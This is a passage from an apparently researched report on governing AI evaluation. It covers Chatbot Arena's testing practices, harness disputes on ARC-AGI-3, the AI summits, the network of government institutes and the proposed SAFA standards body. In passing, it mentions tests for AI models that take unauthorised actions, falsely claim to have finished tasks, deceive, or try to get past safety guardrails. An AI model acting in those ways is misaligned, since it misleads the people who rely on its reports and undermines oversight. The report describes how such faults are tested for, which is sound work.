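How much this matters is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper puts it at about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive.

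On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of votes, a small difference in quality that can still change its rank. When Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the difference was noise because the error margins overlapped. This is true, but it supports the complaint, because a developer that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

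LMArena's point about fresh votes was a better argument, because new votes should eventually remove the luck. They will not remove the advantage of having picked the variant that voters like best. The operators saw no harm in that, and The Decoder quotes them calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models to suit millions of people. Singh and colleagues feared that developers would adapt their models to Arena's voters without making them better in general. Meta gave some grounds for this worry when it entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference. LMArena said in a statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it tightened its policy.

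Developers also gain data from Arena, because they can see what visitors ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. They estimated that all 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena countered that open models accounted for 40.9%, but it was counting both kinds of open model, and its figure is close to the study's combined total of 38.6%.

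Singh and colleagues also trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. Without any, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, an automated test that closely tracks Arena's rankings. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, it won 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps a model with similar questions, but it does not measure how much the model would rise in Arena's own rankings, which are based on human votes.

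Several of the researchers disclosed in the paper that they worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard. They described private testing of many variants as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena answered that it had published its testing rules in March 2024 and that any developer could use them. It also promised to state explicitly that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests the published rules had not made this clear.

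Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, does state it. The operators now keep a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had quietly dropped out of use while the official list had 47. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had wanted the operators to go further by publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to a fixed number of private variants at a time, such as three. The policy sets no such limit and still lets a developer withdraw an unreleased model.

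Arena has become a large business that sells evaluations to AI companies, as LMArena (2026) explained when it announced new investment in January. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put its annualised revenue at $100 million by June. Arena has also moved closer to safety testing. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* describes a new alignment ranking that covers faults such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

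### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs it.

The result also depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages the information kept between moves. At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize ruled out custom harnesses and gave every model the same prompt, with good reason. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score was evidently due in large part to the people who built the harness.

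In July, OpenAI challenged the official set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI instead used two general settings from its own products, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised old material. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

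François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that are open to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

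About five weeks after OpenAI's post, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two official harnesses and published both sets of results on the day of the model's launch. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different levels of reasoning effort, from runs that cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each:

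| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores under each harness, at different effort levels. The harness mattered more than the effort, since Astra scored higher with OpenAI's memory features and no extra reasoning than at maximum effort without them.

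ARC Prize named the Standard harness as its "apples-to-apples comparison across providers". OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9%. Many news outlets then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage made this comparison, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair one, which is still a very large improvement.

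ARC Prize handled the dispute fairly well, because it labelled both results and said which one to use for comparing companies. Using the same harness for everyone can still be unfair if it removes a feature that one company's models need more than another's. However, a developer complained about a test and soon had a second official score that made its model look far better. OpenAI's complaint seems to have been sound, so this need not mean that ARC Prize gave in to pressure. But outsiders have to judge that for themselves, and this is harder because OpenAI's launch post includes praise for Astra from ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt.

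### Safeguards for a benchmark

How well held-out tasks protect a benchmark depends on how the benchmark is run. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize usually has to send its secret games to the developer's servers, so its testing policy requires the developer to agree not to keep the data. ARC Prize calls these tasks "Semi-Private" because some may leak anyway, and it plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also compares scores on public and secret tasks for signs that a model has seen the secret ones. FrontierMath's held-out set of 50 problems has a different weakness, because OpenAI receives the problems and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

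Equal submission rules would have prevented much of the trouble at Arena. A benchmark's keeper could either allow no private entries or give every developer the same number and publish all the scores. It also has to follow its own rules. ARC Prize's policy limits the cost of a single run to $10,000, yet every Astra run in its table cost more. Apart from some open-source entries, its main leaderboard is open only to commercial services with more than $10 million in monthly revenue. ARC Prize wants models that have proved useful beyond the benchmark, but the rule favours large companies.

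Funding disclosures should state who owns the tasks, who can see the answers and whether the funder can approve announcements, as well as the amount paid. ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies and says it names all its donors. It also says that sponsors get no special access and cannot delay results, and that board members and staff with an interest in a company stay out of decisions about it. These are the right promises, but readers mostly have to trust ARC Prize to keep them.

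Versioning means recording which tasks, harness and settings produced a score, and disclosing any changes to them. Arena has kept a public log of changes to its method since July 2025. Developers need to do the same. Fortune found that OpenAI altered five figures in its Astra announcement after publication, according to The Next Web. A rival's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that such numbers often change around a launch, and suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise one.

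Outside audits of benchmarks are harder to arrange because they take a lot of work and few people have a reason to do it. ARC Prize's panel of three academics reviews its policy and general approach rather than each result. The most detailed criticism of SWE-bench Verified, Arena and ARC-AGI-3 came from companies with models on those benchmarks. Competitors have the motive and money to do this work, and their findings can be right, but they are unlikely to look as hard for errors that flatter their own models. A neutral auditor might also need a competitor's consent. Under the terms Epoch AI described in 2025, nobody outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could check the FrontierMath problems and answers without OpenAI's written permission.

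## Conferences, summits and networks of government institutes

Most outside criticism of FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena came after their rules were in force. Meetings can involve outsiders earlier. Researchers present new tests at conferences, ministers make promises about testing at summits, and government institutes compare how they run tests. These meetings cannot force a developer to use a method, but they can make the method respectable or bring it to the attention of an official who needs one.

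### Research conferences

Researchers usually present a test to a conference as a paper. A few volunteer reviewers, mostly other researchers in the field, judge whether the experiments support the claims and recommend whether to accept the paper. After publication, anyone can question it or reuse its code. Reviewers rarely have time to check a benchmark task by task, as OpenAI's engineers did when they found the faults in SWE-bench. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted the original SWE-bench paper for its 2024 meeting. Acceptance suggests that specialists found a method interesting and well described, but it is weak evidence that the scores are right.

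Workshops at the same conferences usually have lighter review and narrower subjects, so researchers can present unfinished tests there. Officials also use conferences to meet researchers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting of government institutes alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, which industry leaders and civil society groups also attended.

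The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a society of researchers led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, has tried to make this contact routine. It held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris in February 2025, just before the city hosted an AI summit. A year later it met at UNESCO's headquarters. Both hosts write principles on AI for governments, so a researcher who presents a test at these conferences may reach its future users. But presenting a test there gives it no formal status, and someone still has to adopt it.

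Singapore's government tried more deliberately to reach agreement in April 2025, when it brought more than 100 people together alongside the ICLR conference. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics from China and the United States, and members of several government institutes. They worked on a list of research problems, which Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues published as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The list covers how to assess risk, build trustworthy systems, and monitor and control them once they are in use.

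The participants in the Singapore Consensus agreed on what research was worth doing, which is much easier than agreeing on the result a model must achieve. They also looked for work that competitors would gain from sharing, as rival aircraft makers share safety information. Testing methods seem suitable for sharing, because a company loses little if its rivals can also detect a dangerous capability. But the Singapore Consensus set no test or threshold, and it is hard to tell how much of the later research would have happened anyway.

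### Industry money at conferences

Technology companies sponsor the large AI conferences, employ many of the authors and fund many of the academics. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, collected public information on the funding of computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They also found that at least two such companies had been top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS, one of the biggest AI conferences, every year since 2015, and that almost all of its workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser with current or recent ties to such a company.

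Later studies measured these ties on a larger scale. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) examined 78,187 publications on language technology and found that industry presence among authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias*, and found that the share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. Of the industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

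These studies show ties and attention, but not that money changed anyone's conclusions. Companies may fund researchers who were already successful, or pay for the computing power that makes a paper influential. Testing whether funding changes conclusions would require comparing what funded and unfunded researchers found when they studied the same thing. Medicine has enough drug trials for this. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers and found that industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than others. AI has few comparable cases, because unfunded teams seldom get to run the same tests on the same unreleased model.

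Even if sponsorship doesn't bias results, it could steer researchers towards some questions and away from others. The studies of ties are more relevant to this worry, but they don't settle it either.

### The summits

The British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the summit's declaration, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also each announced a safety institute there, and several developers agreed to let governments test models before release.

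The institutes survived, but their access to models could still be cut off. The Trump administration later stopped American developers from giving AISI any early access to their models. It lifted that block on 11 October 2026, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). An informal promise at a summit evidently gave AISI little protection when another government objected.

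The ministerial statement issued at Seoul in May 2024 promised work on shared risk thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reports that the statement also covered interoperable guidelines for safety testing, meaning that one country could use another's results. The ministers listed factors that a risk assessment might consider, including a model's capabilities and propensities, its safeguards, foreseeable misuse and the setting in which people use it. Computer Weekly found the statement short on specifics, and the list sets no limits for any of these factors.

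Before the next summit, in Paris, the think tank CFG wrote that many urgent governance problems remained unaddressed or uncoordinated, despite general agreement that they mattered.

The Paris summit of February 2025 did not fill that gap. Radio Romania International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 58 countries endorsed a text that listed safety alongside sustainable development, innovation, human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity. The list of signatories published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) includes China. The United States and Britain did not sign, as MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* reported. Britain, which had started the summit series, complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Much of the attention in Paris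 went to investment, and President Macron announced about €109 billion of planned corporate spending in France.

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and emphasised AI's practical impact, particularly in poorer countries. Developers made voluntary commitments to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to strengthen evaluation across languages and cultures. For testing, these commitments were more concrete than the Paris text, and they addressed a weakness, since safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages. But companies could choose how to carry them out, and the commitments were much narrower than the thresholds governments had discussed at Seoul.

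Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched a more ambitious path in which the summits would develop safeguards, the government institutes would run the first evaluations, and an international agency would eventually monitor compliance. He warned that this might take years or decades, so two years of slow progress do not show that he was wrong. The summits still meet, but they now cover a wider range of subjects, and the institutes have taken over the detailed work on testing.

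### The network of government institutes

The institutes formed an international network in 2024 and began by testing models together. In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its general knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and whether it made up answers about a supplied text. They wanted to learn whether different testers could get comparable results, and found that small differences in method affected the results.

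In February 2025, Singapore led a second exercise, which tested two models in ten languages. The institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Both AI judges and people assessed the answers. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and the reliability of the AI judges also varied. A tester who relied only on an AI judge could therefore mistake the judge's error for a fault in the model, or miss a real fault.

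In their third exercise, in July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents. One strand covered leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the other covered cybersecurity. The institutes focused more on problems with testing methods than on how well the models did. The first two exercises used models with downloadable weights, so the institutes did not need a developer's permission. That made the work more independent, but the institutes can learn little from such joint testing about an unreleased commercial model whose developer controls access.

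The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members, as AISI lists them, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The new name describes the work fairly well, and leaving out the word "safety" probably makes cooperation easier for governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is. Members can agree on how to measure a capability without agreeing on when it should prevent a model's release.

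In February 2026 the network published a post setting out open questions in evaluation. It completed its first best-practice document around the time of the Seoul meeting in July. The document is guidance for third-party evaluators and builds on NIST AI 800-2, a guide from the American standards agency. AISI describes four areas of advice:

- Evaluators should define what they want to find out before choosing a benchmark.
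- They should make results comparable by attending to how the model produces its answers, including its settings, and to how they score those answers.
- They should work through repeated rounds of capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and tools until the model shows what it can really do.
- They should keep proper logs, track results and look for bugs in the test itself.

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 shows why the second and third points matter, because GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the software around it. The guidance is voluntary and does not set a pass mark. It could still become a common reference if laws or contracts require competent testing without defining what counts as competent.

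Three members have since written about questions the network had left open. Singapore's institute asked how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and users, when most methods test only the model inside it. It recommended using realistic test environments and measuring both the outcome and how the system reached it. France's institute considered how to test with limited time, computing power and access. It suggested starting from the decision a test is meant to inform, running light tests first, and running more thorough ones only if the light tests find something.

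Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about a test's purpose and method, but should withhold sensitive biological or cyber data and details of successful jailbreaks. This is sensible, since a published jailbreak can help an attacker and a published test can end up in training data. However, outsiders then have to rely on the evaluator's word for the most worrying results, though institutes can partly check one another if they share the withheld material in confidence.

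### The United Nations in September 2026

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two events that week dealt directly with who should test AI.

UNICEF's *Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation* (2026) reports that more than 100 people attended a side event in New York on 23 September that launched the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation. UNICEF held the event with the UN Human Rights Office and Humane Intelligence. The foundation is separate from the AI Evaluator Forum. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes an unnamed group, probably the foundation, that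 gathered UN officials in New York that month for its official launch. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, gave the closing remarks at that launch and called on nations and AI companies to create standards committees.

Two days earlier, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had launched a joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The leaders call on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with sufficient access for qualified evaluators. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards,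 enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The 20 countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also gives the total as 22 leaders from 20 countries.

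Press reports gave different counts. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* matches the list, with Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) seems to include the Commission as a country, and a count of 21 countries plus the EU is one too many for the launch. In October, Jefferson Public Radio reported "nearly 30 countries", citing Finland's foreign ministry. Later endorsements would explain the higher figure, because the statement stayed open to other leaders.

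The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, sets no technical thresholds and creates no global testing regime. The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because only a government can make a test mandatory and the leaders did not promise to do so. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues that the approach is too slow, because a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He says American and European authorities could act now by enforcing existing laws.

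### How meetings shape what they produce

An organiser influences a meeting first by deciding whom to invite. At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, national leaders had a working lunch with the heads of large technology companies. According to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), European leaders used the summit to call for access to the latest American models, amid concern over American export controls. Governments that want a company's product may be reluctant to threaten the company with strict tests at the same meeting. But excluding the companies would have been a poor solution, because they know what access they can give and what a test would cost them.

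The 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN bodies, and serve for three years in a personal capacity, Business Standard's *New AI panel to give insights on opportunities, risks and impacts* (2026) reports. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to InfoCom's *Ο ΟΗΕ διορίζει σαράντα διεθνείς επιστήμονες για την AI* (2026). This process gives the panel a broader mandate than a meeting whose host chooses the guests. Serving in a personal capacity frees members from government instructions, but does not remove the interests of those who work for AI companies. El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has since invited outside experts to join the panel's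 work, including staff of frontier laboratories and safety institutes.

Agendas matter because a summit's final text seldom covers a subject that had no session. The summits' focus moved from safety at Bletchley to investment in Paris and impact in New Delhi, following the hosts' priorities. Participants can also look for a more favourable forum. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20, under Britain's coming presidency, would take up the September statement because he considered them more focused than the UN.

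Statements lose detail when everyone has to accept the wording. Vagueness helps attract signatures, but an evaluator cannot test a model against vague wording. Stubb preferred a body within the UN, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, relaying Politico, reports that he left the form open so that nobody would reject the idea just for being under the UN. A year earlier, more than 200 public figures and researchers had called for international "red lines" by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* notes that they did not say what the lines should be.

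Even vague wording did not persuade the United States. At the Security Council's briefing on frontier AI on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The same disagreement came up three weeks later at a cybersecurity conference in Singapore. In The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, calls for certified auditors and minimum testing standards like those in accounting. Sean Cairncross, the American national cyber director, objected to waiting for "the lowest common denominator agreement". His concern about speed was reasonable, but a small group of willing partners can leave out the countries and users who would bear the risk.

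Open meetings are useful because people outside the companies can find faults that developers have little reason to look for. At the UNICEF event, speakers complained that most evaluation methods were not designed with children in mind. They wanted tests to allow for differences in age, language and culture, and to check whether a child learns anything as well as whether the child comes to harm. The joint exercise in ten languages also tested safeguards in conditions that an English-language benchmark would miss.

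The protection this gives depends on what outsiders can see. A researcher can rerun a published test and show that it is wrong, as happened with SWE-bench, but a guest at a summit can usually only comment on a draft.

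## Coalitions of companies and evaluators

A coalition's members write the draft standard themselves. They also decide whom to admit and what to keep confidential, so they can discuss things that companies rarely raise in public, such as a newly discovered way around a safeguard. But members often have a direct interest in the result, since some are developers whose models the standard will cover and others are evaluators who hope to apply it.

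### Four coalitions compared

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It is a trade body for large developers, which pay for it and sit on its board. It publishes technical reports on subjects such as dangerous-capability tests and safety frameworks. In 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Outsiders can read the reports but not these exchanges, which are probably more useful.

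MLCommons is an engineering consortium of chipmakers, developers, other technology firms and universities. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software. In December 2024 it released a safety benchmark called AILuminate, which sends a chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts in twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Developers can practise on a separate set. For the top grade, fewer than 0.1% of a chatbot's answers may break the rules. The lower grades depend on a comparison with reference models. If r is the reference models' share of bad answers and v is the tested model's share, the model earns a "Good" when

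0.5r ≤ v ≤ 1.5r

So "Good" means about as safe as the reference models, which may or may not be safe enough. A consortium of competitors can agree on a relative grade more easily than on how much harm is tolerable.

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit trade association best known for supporting open-source software, hosts the Appia Foundation. Linux Foundation projects usually divide control between two groups. A governing board, with seats for the companies that pay the highest dues, controls the budget. A technical committee of active contributors decides what goes into a specification. If Appia follows this pattern, a large developer can pay for influence over its priorities, but a small firm or a university can still change its specifications by contributing to the technical work.

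The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of organisations that test models, such as METR and Transluce. The forum uses its AEF-1 standard and the open letter on embedded evaluators to set out the conditions under which outsiders should do this work. Developers are not members, so they cannot vote down a condition they dislike, but they can ignore it or hire an evaluator with less demanding conditions.

| Coalition | Members | Main funders | Who decides | Output | Power over members |
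|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Large developers | Member companies | Member companies, through the board | Technical reports and confidential information-sharing | Can refuse admission, but cannot fine a member or hold back a model |
| MLCommons | Chipmakers, developers, other technology firms, universities | Members and sponsors | Working groups of members, which look for consensus | Benchmarks, including MLPerf and AILuminate | Controls its official results and the use of its benchmarks' names |
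| Appia Foundation (usual Linux Foundation pattern) | Organisations that choose to join | Member companies | Top-paying members on budget, contributors on technical content | Open specifications and software | Little, since adoption is voluntary |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Evaluators | Members rely heavily on grants and donations | Evaluators | AEF-1 and the open letter on embedding | Peer pressure |

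None of the four groups can make a developer submit a model for testing or delay a release. MLCommons comes closest to having a sanction, because it can forbid a company from advertising a result that broke the rules. The evaluators' coalition is the most independent from developers and has the least to offer them.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, called on the United States to create a stronger standards body under federal oversight. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

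The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. Any model above the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it was made and whether or not people could download it. Smaller models from startups and universities would be exempt. Developers would at first share frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, deception and attempts to get past safety guardrails, with help from federal agencies and national laboratories on national security matters. It would initially develop these tests in consultation with developers, and later write its own secret ones. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass these tests before its developer could deploy it in the American market.

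Hassabis did not specify who would decide that the process had proved itself. This is a serious gap because whoever decides would control when the rules became binding. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews, but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

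Many technology executives liked the idea. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI adviser and usually opposed technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. But the leading developers wanted different things from government. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei favoured a federal agency, like the aviation regulator, that could block releases from its first day. Altman wanted an American-led international forum that certified countries as well as companies.

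Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to have the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year. The timetable seemed less far-fetched a few days later, when Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Kahn explains that under that plan, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, would also supervise the AI body.

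The federal version then stalled, and accounts differ slightly on why. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the technology news site The Information, attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both could be true, since the two executives may have swayed officials. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

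According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were already in discussions before Amodei's essay of 12 September called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI said publicly that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

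The details come from unnamed sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a body without government oversight that the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. 李 lists its proposed functions:

- SAFA would support outside tests of models before release.
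- It would write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made.
- It would set up a system for recognising qualified audit firms and individual auditors.

The last two could fill gaps, because companies have been free to interpret their own promises and accreditation of AI auditors barely exists. But if three developers control the body that decides who is qualified to audit them, they have a new way to exclude an auditor they find difficult.

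The working group had discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, were possible scientific advisers. Nobody had yet approached some of the candidates, and others may no longer be under consideration.

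Few people have the right expertise and no stake in the outcome, as the list of advisers shows. Barnes's organisation tests models from companies that would found SAFA, and might apply for SAFA's recognition itself. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body whose work SAFA might duplicate. Either could give excellent technical advice, but would need to stay out of some decisions.

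The working group had not settled whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which already does some testing. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models, so they wanted SAFA to add more tests. Membership was also undecided. The group did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. No one had explained what SAFA would do to a company that broke its rules.

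As of early December 2026, SAFA was still best regarded as a plan. OpenAI's statement of 15 September confirmed joint work on a standards body but did not announce a launch. Stan had not independently verified the later report. A claim that SAFA is already operating would need support from an announcement by the companies.

The Dumfries House Principles for AI are a separate initiative from SAFA, though the two could easily be confused. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes how executives from all three companies helped to launch the principles at a Buckingham Palace reception on 4 December. Hassabis, who had stopped running Google's AI work in August and become chair of Google DeepMind, was the principles' best-known supporter in the industry. The principles ask those who develop and deploy AI to share responsibility for foreseeable harms,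 but their backers did not design them to shape future regulation.

### How far the FINRA comparison holds

FINRA is a private nonprofit, but most of its power comes from public law. A broker that deals with the public must generally belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business, and a person it bars cannot work for any of its members.

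Its by-laws require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from within it. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large ones. A similar guarantee of seats for small firms would matter to the smaller AI developers who fear exclusion. A public majority is not a complete safeguard, however. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn of "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually changes its priorities.

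FINRA's staff can demand documents and testimony from members, and can discipline those who refuse. If the staff bring a case, a hearing panel decides it and can fine, suspend, expel or bar the accused. The accused can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. This gives members some protection from unfair treatment by their competitors.

Besides hearing appeals, the SEC can change FINRA's rules on its own initiative and remove FINRA officers for serious failures. FINRA must also file its own rule changes with the SEC, and most need the SEC's approval. Courts have treated this supervision as important to FINRA's legal position. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably could not legally exercise that much power alone.

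Even with these arrangements, critics consider FINRA too soft. Kahn quotes its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, as saying that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA also has the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted". It did not label any firm in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises firms that bring securities lawsuits, so it is not neutral, but it based its count on public records of complaints, regulatory events and links to expelled firms.

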